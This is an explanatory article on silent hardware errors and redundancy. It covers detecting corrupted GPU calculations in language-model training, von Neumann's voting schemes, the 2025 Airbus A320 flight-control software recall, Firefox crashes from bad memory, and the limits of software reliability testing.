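Rounding causes more trouble in practice. Models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it stores 1,001 as 1,000. The two sides of the check then differ slightly even on a GPU that works correctly. A program has to tolerate those differences to avoid constant false alarms, but it may then miss real errors. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on defective machines and could not get the checksums to detect errors reliably.

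A GPU's matrix unit multiplies 16-bit numbers, adds up the results in 32 bits, and rounds only at the end. AEGIS calculates its checksum from the 32-bit totals before that rounding. In tests with artificial errors, a checksum taken after rounding detected errors equally well only when they were about 10,000 times larger. In production, the checksums taken after rounding never located a real fault.

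A mismatch does not prove an error, so AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy and recalculates it while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports an error only if the second result differs from the first in at least one bit.

The system also uses a similar relation for attention, the operation in which a language model weighs the other words in its text. The weights for each word add up to 1, so certain column sums must agree before and after a later calculation. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that such relations are hard or impossible to find for a model's many nonlinear operations.

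For these, AEGIS compares results that the program calculates twice anyway. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later in the same step. The two versions should match exactly. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint by combining its numbers with exclusive-or. Each bit of the fingerprint is a parity bit for one position in all the numbers, so a single wrong bit changes the fingerprint. This method caught 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums, including warnings about unusually large discrepancies, caught the other six.

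### Replay

Checking every calculation would be slow. When Zheng and colleagues calculated a fingerprint after every GPU operation, training took nearly eight times as long, and the extra work changed the timing enough that two defective GPUs made errors less often. ByteDance's other approach is to wait for a symptom, such as a jump in the loss, and then rerun the same steps from a recent saved copy of the model. The company compares results between GPUs because a defective one may either repeat its mistake or get the second attempt right.

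Replay works only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same answer twice. Training is often not deterministic, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Thousands of GPU threads finish their additions in varying order, and a failed network card can change the order in which GPUs combine their results. Moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did.

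Zheng and colleagues fixed the random number seeds, the order of additions and the order of communication in ordinary training as well as in replay, so that a replay repeats what happened when the error occurred. This made no measurable difference to speed and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

Their system, SDCHunter, then works in two stages:

- It splits the GPUs into two halves and gives both the same data. Each half calculates fingerprints at the points where one group of GPUs passes its results to the next. If the fingerprints differ, a third copy on spare machines shows which half is wrong. Operators remove the suspect group and restart training, usually within an hour.
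- Away from the main job, it replays the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy one and compares every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the operation and the GPU that performed it.

The system found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. It caught every defective GPU in a comparison based on real incidents, but that comparison could not include defects that had never raised an alarm. In tests with artificial errors it caught 91 per cent.

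Bit-for-bit comparison alone cannot distinguish a hardware fault from a software bug. AEGIS once raised an alarm when the GPU had calculated correctly, because the training software had written data outside the memory reserved for it.

### What a wrong number does to a language model

A training step has a forward pass, which calculates the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients. A gradient gives the direction and amount by which each parameter should change. The effect of a wrong number depends on which pass produced it and how far off it is.

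Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small models on a single GPU. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its scale as a power of two, and seven fraction bits, which give its digits. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its value, and flips in the fraction and sign bits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping the exponent bit worth 8 or 16 multiplies or divides the number by 256 or 65,536, and these flips raised the loss. Flips in higher exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), an invalid value that spreads to every calculation that uses it.

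Most real errors may be too small to matter. In Alibaba's defective processors, wrong decimal calculations usually had errors in the fraction bits, and one of ByteDance's GPUs gave results that were off by less than 0.001.

Errors in the forward pass usually caused a brief jump in the loss at most, but errors in the backward pass corrupted the gradients and therefore the parameters. Training programs limit this damage with gradient clipping, which multiplies every gradient by *t*/*G* when their combined size *G* exceeds a limit *t*. When one wrong number makes *G* infinite, the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from that step. Altenbernd and colleagues expect that a single GPU in a large cluster could waste a step's work by thousands of others in this way, though they did not test it.

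They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps. The final loss of the smallest model rose from 3.50 to 3.61. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. When the program checked for unusually large parameter changes and repeated the suspect step, the loss returned to 3.50, and the monitoring added about 1 per cent to the running time. However, the repeated steps were free of faults by design, whereas a defective GPU might produce another fault when it repeats a step.

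A permanent fault does more harm because it keeps returning. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded the patterns of wrong numbers that got past its built-in checks. They then reproduced these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small models on 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty. Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs ended with a model as good as one trained without faults. For the smaller model, the outcome depended on the number format:

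| Format | Unchanged | Finished, but quality changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The 8-bit format has the most crashes but almost no silent damage. An operator may prefer it because a crash only wastes time, while a silently damaged model may go into use.

Faults in no more than one percent of training steps made no measurable difference to the final quality. At higher rates, some runs recovered after each jump in the loss and others never did. In other runs, the loss settled at a worse level without any invalid values to trigger an alarm. In still others, the loss looked normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run.

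Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the parameters did little harm, which seems to contradict the single-GPU experiments. Part of the explanation is that 16 GPUs average these gradients, so an error from one shrinks to a sixteenth of its size unless it produces an infinite value.

Ma and colleagues tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results, and paired each with a healthy one. The error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1 per cent of their true size. During training from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on the healthy and defective machines, although the parameters drifted apart. When Ma and colleagues adapted an existing model with seven billion parameters to answer exam-style questions, most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from those of the healthy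 machine's model by no more than reordering the training data would cause.

Tyagi and colleagues found less reassuring results. Some of their models with normal loss scored lower on two language tests than models trained without faults. But their models were about a twentieth of the size, and the simulated faults could strike much more often than real ones.

One of the 15 machines ruined its model, which answered none of one set of questions correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy machine's model. The loss had jumped near the end of training, when too few steps remained for the model to recover. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but halfway through training, and their models finished with normal scores.

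## Redundant computers and the Airbus A320 recall

ByteDance needed a third copy of a calculation to find out which of two disagreeing groups of GPUs was wrong, and its engineers could stop the job while they looked. An aircraft has to keep flying when a computer fails, so manufacturers install several flight-control computers that check or replace one another. The extra computers help only if they seldom fail together and the software that compares their results works. In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to remove a software update from about 6,000 aircraft because the update had left one of these computers vulnerable to corrupted data.

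### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in lectures in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Computers then ran on vacuum tubes, which failed often. Von Neumann asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes gave a wrong answer, including the parts that did the checking.

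Errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. If a bit passes through 100 gates in a row, and each gate has a 1 per cent chance of inverting it by mistake, the bit comes out wrong 43 per cent of the time, which is little better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to make three copies of each calculation and feed the results into a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs share. If each input is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. The gate itself also errs, with probability *ε*, and then outputs the opposite value. The chance of a wrong output is therefore

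*η*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

With *ε* at 1 per cent, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent and stays there however many stages follow. To see what happens at other values of *ε*, let *d* be the distance between the error rate and one half, which is a coin toss. The formula then becomes *d*′ = (1 − 2*ε*)(3*d*/2 − 2*d*³). A small *d* can grow only if (1 − 2*ε*) × 3/2 is greater than 1, which requires *ε* to be less than 1/6. Above that threshold, every stage brings the output closer to a coin toss. At *ε* = 0.2, *d* shrinks by at least a tenth each time.

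This scheme needs a great deal of hardware, because the three inputs have independent errors only if each comes from its own copy of all the circuitry before it. The number of copies triples at every stage, so after ten stages the machine would need 59,049 copies of its first part. Von Neumann therefore proposed a second scheme, in which a bundle of many wires carries each bit and extra gates restore agreement among the wires after every step. It works only if each gate errs less than about once in a hundred operations. For gates that err once in 200, von Neumann calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would fail in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 wires in only about one in six billion.

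Modern circuits have error rates so far below these thresholds that engineers rarely need to protect each gate. They can instead use a few copies of the whole computer and compare the results at the end.

### Three computers and a vote

The standard arrangement is triple modular redundancy, in which three computers, called channels, do the same calculation and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If each channel is wrong with probability *p*, there are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and one way for all three to be wrong, with probability *p*³. The sum is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is one in 1,000, the error rate falls to about one in 330,000. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because two channels that are wrong in different ways give the voter no majority, and it can then raise an alarm.

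The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as a lost power supply, overheating or a mistake in the shared software, makes several channels fail together. Suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures are of this kind and affect all three:

```
independent failures      3 × (0.99 × 10⁻³)²     2.9 × 10⁻⁶
common-cause failures     0.01 × 10⁻³            1.0 × 10⁻⁵
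total                                            1.3 × 10⁻⁵
```

The small common share now accounts for more than three quarters of the total, and three channels are only 77 times better than one, not 330 times. Adding more channels hardly helps. With five, three would have to fail independently, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸, but the common-cause term would still be 10⁻⁵. If each channel became ten times more reliable and the common share stayed at 1 per cent, common causes would account for an even larger part of the failures, 97 per cent. Designers therefore put much of their effort into keeping channels independent. They use separate power and cooling and sometimes separately written programs, though such programs can also fail together.

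Voting works well against particle strikes because a single particle rarely disturbs more than one box, but it needs a reliable voter. If the voter errs once in 10,000 times, the whole system's error rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times the total above. Designers therefore keep the voter very simple or, as von Neumann did, make copies of it too.

The channels also have to compute the same thing. Three computers that read their sensors at slightly different moments will get slightly different numbers, so a voter on an aircraft usually cannot require exact agreement. It may instead take the middle value, or reject any channel that stays too far from the others for too long. Such rules can have gaps. In 2008, one of the three units that measure airspeed and angle on a Qantas Airbus A330 began to send false spikes in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, while the other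 two worked correctly. SIDC reports the Australian investigators' explanation that two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the flight-control software's filter. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The investigators considered it extremely unlikely that a particle strike caused the spikes.

Voting does not help for long if nobody repairs a broken channel, because the other two must then both keep working. If one computer lasts ten years on average and fails at a constant rate, three with a voter last only 8.3 years on average without repair. But the triple system is much more reliable than a single computer over a flight of a few hours, and mechanics can replace a broken unit afterwards. A transient error requires no new hardware, but the channel must recover the correct data from elsewhere, for the same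 reason that memory needs scrubbing.

### How aircraft guard against flipped bits

Satellites often carry processors and memory made to withstand radiation. Airliners don't, because these parts are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power, according to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) by Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software. Airliners typically have ECC memory, but it does not protect the registers and caches inside the processor. Redundant computers are the main defence against bit flips there, and careful programming also helps.

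In the early 2000s Daniels worked on the software that raises and lowers the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The system already had several redundant channels, but the regulator also required protection within the software. The team analysed which data were critical and kept three copies of each such value, one of them with every bit inverted. The number 5, in eight bits, would look like this:

```
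first copy      00000101
second copy     00000101
third copy      11111010
```

If a particle flips the last bit of the first copy, that copy becomes a 4. The program inverts the third copy back, finds that it matches the second, and restores the 5. The inverted copy also helps detect faults that push many cells the same way. If a failure set every bit in all three copies to 0, three plain copies would all read 0, but the inverted one would decode as 255, revealing the fault. The program should then raise an alarm instead of taking a vote, because the two plain copies would still match and the vote would return 0.

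The A380 software also counted the corruptions it found. Daniels has not seen the totals but suspects that flips are quite common at cruising altitude and that most systems cope with them. A guide to the DO-178C standard lists many other precautions, such as repeating a calculation, filtering inputs, periodically emptying the cache, and checking that an address is in the permitted range before using it. Programmers have to apply most of these to each variable or function separately, so new code does not automatically get the same protection as old code.

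Regulators also knew about the hazard. In a 2021 bulletin, *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) listed fly-by-wire controls and autopilots among the systems that particles could disturb. It warned that mechanics might be unable to reproduce the malfunction and would return the equipment to service with the entry "no fault found". The agency did not then consider the risk serious enough to issue a mandatory order.

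### JetBlue flight 1230

The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. They move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. One ELAC controls these surfaces while the other monitors it and is ready to take over, according to Wise (2026), in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*.

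Airbus had developed L104, a version of the ELAC software, to make loss of control less likely. Airbus computers normally prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, such as raising the nose until the wings stall. After some equipment failures, the software falls back to alternate law, a mode with fewer of these protections. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that the older software had no pitch protection in this mode. L104 limited how far the nose could rise, and it kept other protections working after the loss of both yaw dampers, which steady the aircraft from side to side. Airbus recommended the upgrade to airlines in its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024).

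On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in clear weather and smooth air, with the autopilot on. At 17:48 UTC the nose pitched down without any command from the crew. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but the movement was abrupt enough to throw people and a service cart against the ceiling. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account republished by the independent website NTSB Reports. The crew landed at Tampa.

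Wise reports that the flight recorder showed the forces on the passengers matched a movement of the elevator, so the aircraft's own controls had caused the dive, not turbulence. JetBlue's technicians blamed the second ELAC and replaced it. According to their report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the system then passed its test and they found no further faults. Engineers at Thales, which made both ELACs, examined them in France with NTSB investigators present and found no physical damage. The lack of damage is consistent with a soft error, but also with many programming mistakes.

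Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics, and ruled out every scenario except corruption by radiation. On 28 November it sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). The vulnerability affected the ELAC B when it ran L104, but not the ELAC B with earlier software or the newer ELAC E with any software. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

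EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the change mandatory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft needed it, roughly 60 per cent of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Mechanics could load the older software on most of them, but about 1,000 of the oldest needed different hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of work per aircraft, at a labour cost of $255. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

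EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued on 8 July 2026. The new order still forbids L104 on the affected aircraft but allows any later ELAC that Airbus approves, whereas the first allowed only L103+.

### Was it a particle?

The evidence for a particle strike on this flight is indirect. Airbus ruled out the alternatives it thought of and could simulate, but any damaged bit would have disappeared when the computer restarted or overwrote its data. Wise describes a neutron that hit a silicon atom in the ELAC's memory and made the computer miscalculate the aircraft's attitude. This is a reasonable account of how such an event could happen, but nobody observed these steps.

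The Sun's part in the incident is more doubtful. SIDC found that no solar proton event was in progress and considers an ordinary cosmic ray more likely. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt flight-control data, which many readers took to mean that a solar storm had struck the flight. The alert is compatible with SIDC's finding, because it describes the conditions to which L104 was vulnerable, not the conditions on 30 October. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the regional office of the United Nations aviation agency, does state that solar radiation was elevated during the incident. But it gives no measurements and is mainly advice to governments, so SIDC's finding is better supported.

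A strong solar storm did follow on 11 November, when L104 was still in service. Radiation at cruising altitude rose to almost ten times its normal level, and scientists estimated that aircraft memory might suffer up to 60 flips per gigabyte per hour. The size of the ELAC's memory is not public, but as an illustration, a computer with one megabyte of exposed memory would have a flip about every 17 hours at that rate, and a thousand such computers in the air would have nearly 60 an hour in total. Still, the official alerts and directives mention no event other than JetBlue's. If the storm did cause flips in ELACs running L104, very few can have occurred where and when they could move the elevator.

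### What the software update changed

Investigators have not published the mechanism. According to a preliminary notice from the French accident bureau, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the dive "likely" occurred during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. Wise describes the switchover as what rescued the aircraft, with the second computer detecting the error and taking over. But if the dive began during the switchover, the switchover itself might have been part of the problem. The NTSB's published account does not settle this.

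The official bodies also differ in how much they claim. Airbus identified a vulnerability in the combination of L104 and ELAC B hardware. EASA (2026) went further when it announced its July directive, saying the directive addressed "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". In the directive itself, however, EASA calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB used nearly the same words about the design of the ELAC software. According to Wise, the NTSB's final report was still to come in August 2026. Until it appears, there is no official finding of the probable cause.

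Daniels makes a more specific guess. L104 may have introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and whose critical data lacked enough protection, such as being stored in three copies. Neither redundancy nor software would then catch a flip in that data, so it could affect the elevator. This would explain why earlier versions were unaffected on the same hardware, and it fits the way programmers add such protection piece by piece. But Airbus has not released the design, and other explanations would fit the same facts. For example, a new function might be cross-checked properly but still act on a wrong value before the check was complete.

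Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that he could easily see how software could make a computer more resilient to particles, but not how it could make one less resilient, except by removing code that had provided the resilience. Daniels's guess adds another possibility, that the update removes nothing but its new code lacks the protection that surrounds the old code.

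In both cases the particles strike as often as before, but the protection misses a larger share of the resulting errors. The rate of harmful errors is the rate of flips multiplied by the share missed. Suppose a computer has one flip in 10,000 hours and the protection misses one flip in 100,000. Harmful errors then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an update raises the missed share to one in 1,000, the rate rises a hundredfold to 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though the hardware is the same.

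Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such a change, because the new software gives correct results as long as no bit flips. Engineers have to flip bits deliberately in every value that can influence the controls, and do so again whenever the software changes. Measuring the chips cannot replace these tests, because the flip rate is only one of the two factors.

The update also gave the whole fleet the same weakness. In its alert, Airbus told mechanics to change the software in both ELACs of each affected aircraft. A single particle was unlikely to strike both computers, so the second one still helped, but a solar storm would have raised the flip rate at once in thousands of aircraft running the same vulnerable program. Replacing one computer, as JetBlue did at first, could not have removed the weakness if the replacement also ran L104.

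Aircraft that went back to L103+ lost the protections that L104 had added, and EASA's July directive required airlines to amend their flight manuals accordingly. Daniels assumes that Airbus intends to restore those protections in a later version that bit flips cannot disturb.

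## Software bugs compared with hardware faults

A software bug is a design fault, a mistake that somebody made in specifying or writing the program. Most faulty programs misbehave without a particle strike, but the L104 software in Airbus's A320s probably needed one. Airbus dealt with the weakness mainly by loading an older program, which would not have fixed a broken chip.

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right date until 28 February 2100 and then shows 29 February, although 2100 is not a leap year. Every copy makes the same mistake on the same day. Replacing the memory modules does not fix the error, and neither does ECC, which only preserves the instructions as the programmer wrote them.

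| | Particle strike | Defective chip | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation | Right | Often wrong again | Wrong again |
| Repeat it on another machine | Right | Right | Wrong again |
| Effect of age | None | Usually more errors | None |
| Cure | Rewrite the data | Replace the part | Correct the program everywhere |

Hardware can have design faults too. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide certain pairs of numbers incorrectly, and every chip of that version gave the same wrong answers. Such a fault belongs in the last column, even though it is in the hardware.

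"The same input" has to include the state of the machine. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment is described below, found a function that returned no value on one path through its code, so the program used whatever was already in that memory location. The result was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others. Bugs that depend on the relative timing of threads behave similarly, and programmers can easily mistake them for hardware faults.

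A bug can also look random when its behaviour is perfectly regular. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but that the world sends it inputs in an unpredictable order. If a share *p* of inputs triggers the bug and *K* inputs arrive each hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

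1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*)

If a program handles *K* inputs an hour and each has a probability *p* of triggering a bug, engineers can model it like a chip with a constant failure rate of *Kp* per hour. A bug triggered by one input in a billion, in a program that handles ten inputs a second, causes a failure about once in 27,800 hours, or a little over three years. That is a rate of 36,000 FIT (failures per billion hours). But a thousand copies of the program all fail together if they receive the same triggering input, whereas a thousand chips with that failure rate fail at different times.

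### Firefox crashes and bad memory

In 2026 Gabriele Svelto, the Mozilla engineer in charge of the Firefox browser's stability, published figures that put hardware's share of crashes higher than earlier estimates had. In one week Mozilla received about 470,000 crash reports, and its software flagged about 25,000 of them, or 5 per cent, as possibly caused by bit flips. Programmers have generally assumed that bugs cause nearly all crashes on home computers.

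The flag depends on how programs find their data. A pointer is a number that gives the address of something in memory. A 64-bit program can address far more memory than it uses, so if one bit of a pointer flips, the new address usually leads nowhere. The operating system then stops the program, as it did with the list of ten entries in the first section. In this example, written in hexadecimal, bit 45 has flipped:

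```
intended address    00007f2c4a103b40    valid data
address used        00005f2c4a103b40    nothing there, crash
```

A crash report contains the bad address, the values in the processor's registers and a map of the memory the program could use. To look for a bit flip, the code in docs.rs' *minidump-processor 0.26.1* flips each bit of the bad address in turn and checks whether the result lies in memory where the attempted operation (reading, writing or running code) was allowed. If so, that result may be the address the program should have used.

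The software also gives each candidate a confidence value. According to the documentation on docs.rs, the evidence includes other registers that hold nearby addresses, since programs tend to work on one region of memory at a time. An address such as 8 is weak evidence of a bit flip because, although it is one flip away from zero, programming mistakes often produce small numbers like that.

Chance matches should be rare. If a program uses 4 gigabytes of the 128 terabytes it can address, a random address has about one chance in 32,768 of being valid. Trying 47 flips raises the chance of a match to about one in 700. But bugs don't produce random addresses, and Svelto says that a program that runs just past the end of a block of data can trigger a false alarm, but that this is uncommon.

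As a second check, Mozilla runs a small program when the whole browser crashes. The program writes patterns into memory, reads them back and compares them, testing at most one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) for at most three seconds. It found one real hardware problem for every two crashes that the flag attributed to a bit flip. Svelto does not say whether the hardware problems and the flagged crashes came from the same machines, but such a short test would be unlikely to find that many defects if the flagged crashes were mostly software bugs.

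The 5 per cent is the share of reports that were flagged. Svelto doubled it to "up to 10%" because the method misses many flips, such as those in ordinary data. Firefox code written in Rust also tends to detect an impossible value and stop in an orderly way, which removes the trace. These are good reasons to expect a higher figure, but the factor of two is a judgement. The 15 per cent in the Tom's Hardware headline *Memory bit flips cause up to 15% of Firefox crashes* excludes crashes in which the computer ran out of memory or another resource. For 10 per cent to become 15, those crashes must make up about a third of all reports.

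These figures do not measure the share of computers with bad memory, because users choose whether to send reports and a defective machine crashes again and again. If one computer in a hundred had bad memory and crashed ten times as often from that cause as a typical computer does from bugs, bad memory would cause 9 per cent of all crashes. Mozilla cannot check this directly, because it designed the reports so that they cannot be traced to a single user. The percentage of crashes caused by hardware also depends on the software, since a browser with twice as many bugs would have a lower percentage on the same machines.

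Most of the flagged crashes probably come from defective memory. Svelto found that these crashes correlate very strongly with the age of the machine but not significantly with the solar cycle, and thinks cosmic rays contribute almost nothing. Some crashes come from other hardware, including processors that users run faster than their rated speed. For the typical user with sound memory, browsers still crash mainly because of bugs and exhausted resources. If an old laptop crashes in many different programs, a memory test is a better first step than reinstalling the software.

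### Names with one wrong bit

Flips that cause no crash are harder to count, but some leave a recognisable mark in text. Each letter is a pattern of eight bits, so a single flip changes one character into another. florian's 2022 Mozilla bug report, *Some data appears with incorrect labels*, lists misspelled labels that Firefox had sent back. In one, "active" had become "ac|ive". The letter t is 01110100 and the vertical bar is 01111100. Five such labels came from five users in five countries, and each wrong character differed from the right one by one bit. A software bug would probably have produced the same misspelling for many users.

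In Mozilla's *This Week in Glean* (2022), another engineer tried to connect these errors with a solar storm but could not find daily radiation figures for each location. The engineer also estimated that cosmic rays might have flipped 11 million bits in four weeks of Firefox data. This estimate applied an old rule of thumb, one flip a month for every 256 megabytes, as if all the data had stayed in memory for a month. If each item stayed for an hour, the estimate would fall to about 17,000.

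Such errors can make a computer contact the wrong server. In 2011 the security researcher Artem Dinaburg registered 31 domain names, each one bit different from one of eight legitimate names. For example, flipping one bit in the letter r turns microsoft.com into mic2osoft.com. If the flip happens in memory after the user has typed the address correctly, or after a program has read it from a web page, the computer looks up the wrong name and contacts its owner's server. Dinaburg called registering such names bitsquatting. Over about seven months, the 31 names received 52,317 requests, or about eight a day each.

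The abstract of the 2011 Black Hat talk *Bit-squatting* attributes such errors to poor manufacturing, radiation and heat. The cause of a particular error cannot be determined from the requests. Nor can the rate of bit flips, because one corrupted name in a stored page can produce many requests and nobody knows how many devices could have sent them. But the experiment did show that flips too rare for any one user to notice add up to a steady flow of requests across the internet. Vissers, Barron and colleagues later studied the same trick against nameservers, the computers that translate names into addresses, in *The Wolf of Name Street*. An attacker who controls a nameserver can redirect every domain that relies on it.

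### What a clean test proves

Engineers can measure how often memory chips fail by monitoring millions of them, as the studies of supercomputers did over billions of chip-hours. Measuring a program's failure rate is harder, and practically impossible for the most dangerous uses.

Suppose a program passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate per test is *p*, the chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

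```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0
p ≈ 3/n
```

A thousand tests without a failure therefore show only that the program probably fails less than three times in a thousand. The same rule holds for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Designers of flight controls often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is over 340,000 years.

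Running many copies at once shortens the wait, as long as the copies receive different inputs. Six thousand aircraft that each flew ten hours a day would still take 137 years to accumulate three billion hours. Any change to the program would also restart the count, because the earlier hours tested a different version.

Butler and Finelli worked out a similar case, a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined an apparent shortcut, recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extending the trend. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last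 of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Chip makers can speed up their tests by putting a chip in front of a radioactive source, as May and Woods did with polonium. Software testers can only feed in inputs faster, which helps when a system normally receives few of them. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that handles one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 16 months of testing. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second and already use much of the computer's capacity, which leaves little room to speed up the tests.

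Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is one half. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, the program must already have run for about a billion hours without failing. An assessor with other grounds for confidence can claim more, but the claim then rests on those grounds. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

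Testing can still measure reliability when the target is less extreme. Showing that software fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred computers can complete in less than two weeks. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

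### Separately written programs that fail together

Redundant hardware reaches very low failure rates by combining parts that fail at different times. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed doing the same with software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

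Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, working separately and without discussing the project, wrote a small anti-missile program in Pascal that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

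Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, nearly 1 per cent, although it had passed its 200 tests. This is not surprising, because by the 3/*n* rule 200 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent. A program this bad would pass all 200 tests about one time in seven.

If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher. They rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though the evidence was much stronger than that. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

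Voting still improved reliability. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of about 0.00004 for groups of three versions, roughly 17 times lower than for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. Common-cause failures limit redundant computers in a similar way, but separate power supplies and cooling cannot remove a mistake that several programmers share.

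About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but can differ when the computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle is 180 degrees, not zero, if its corner is at the middle point. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

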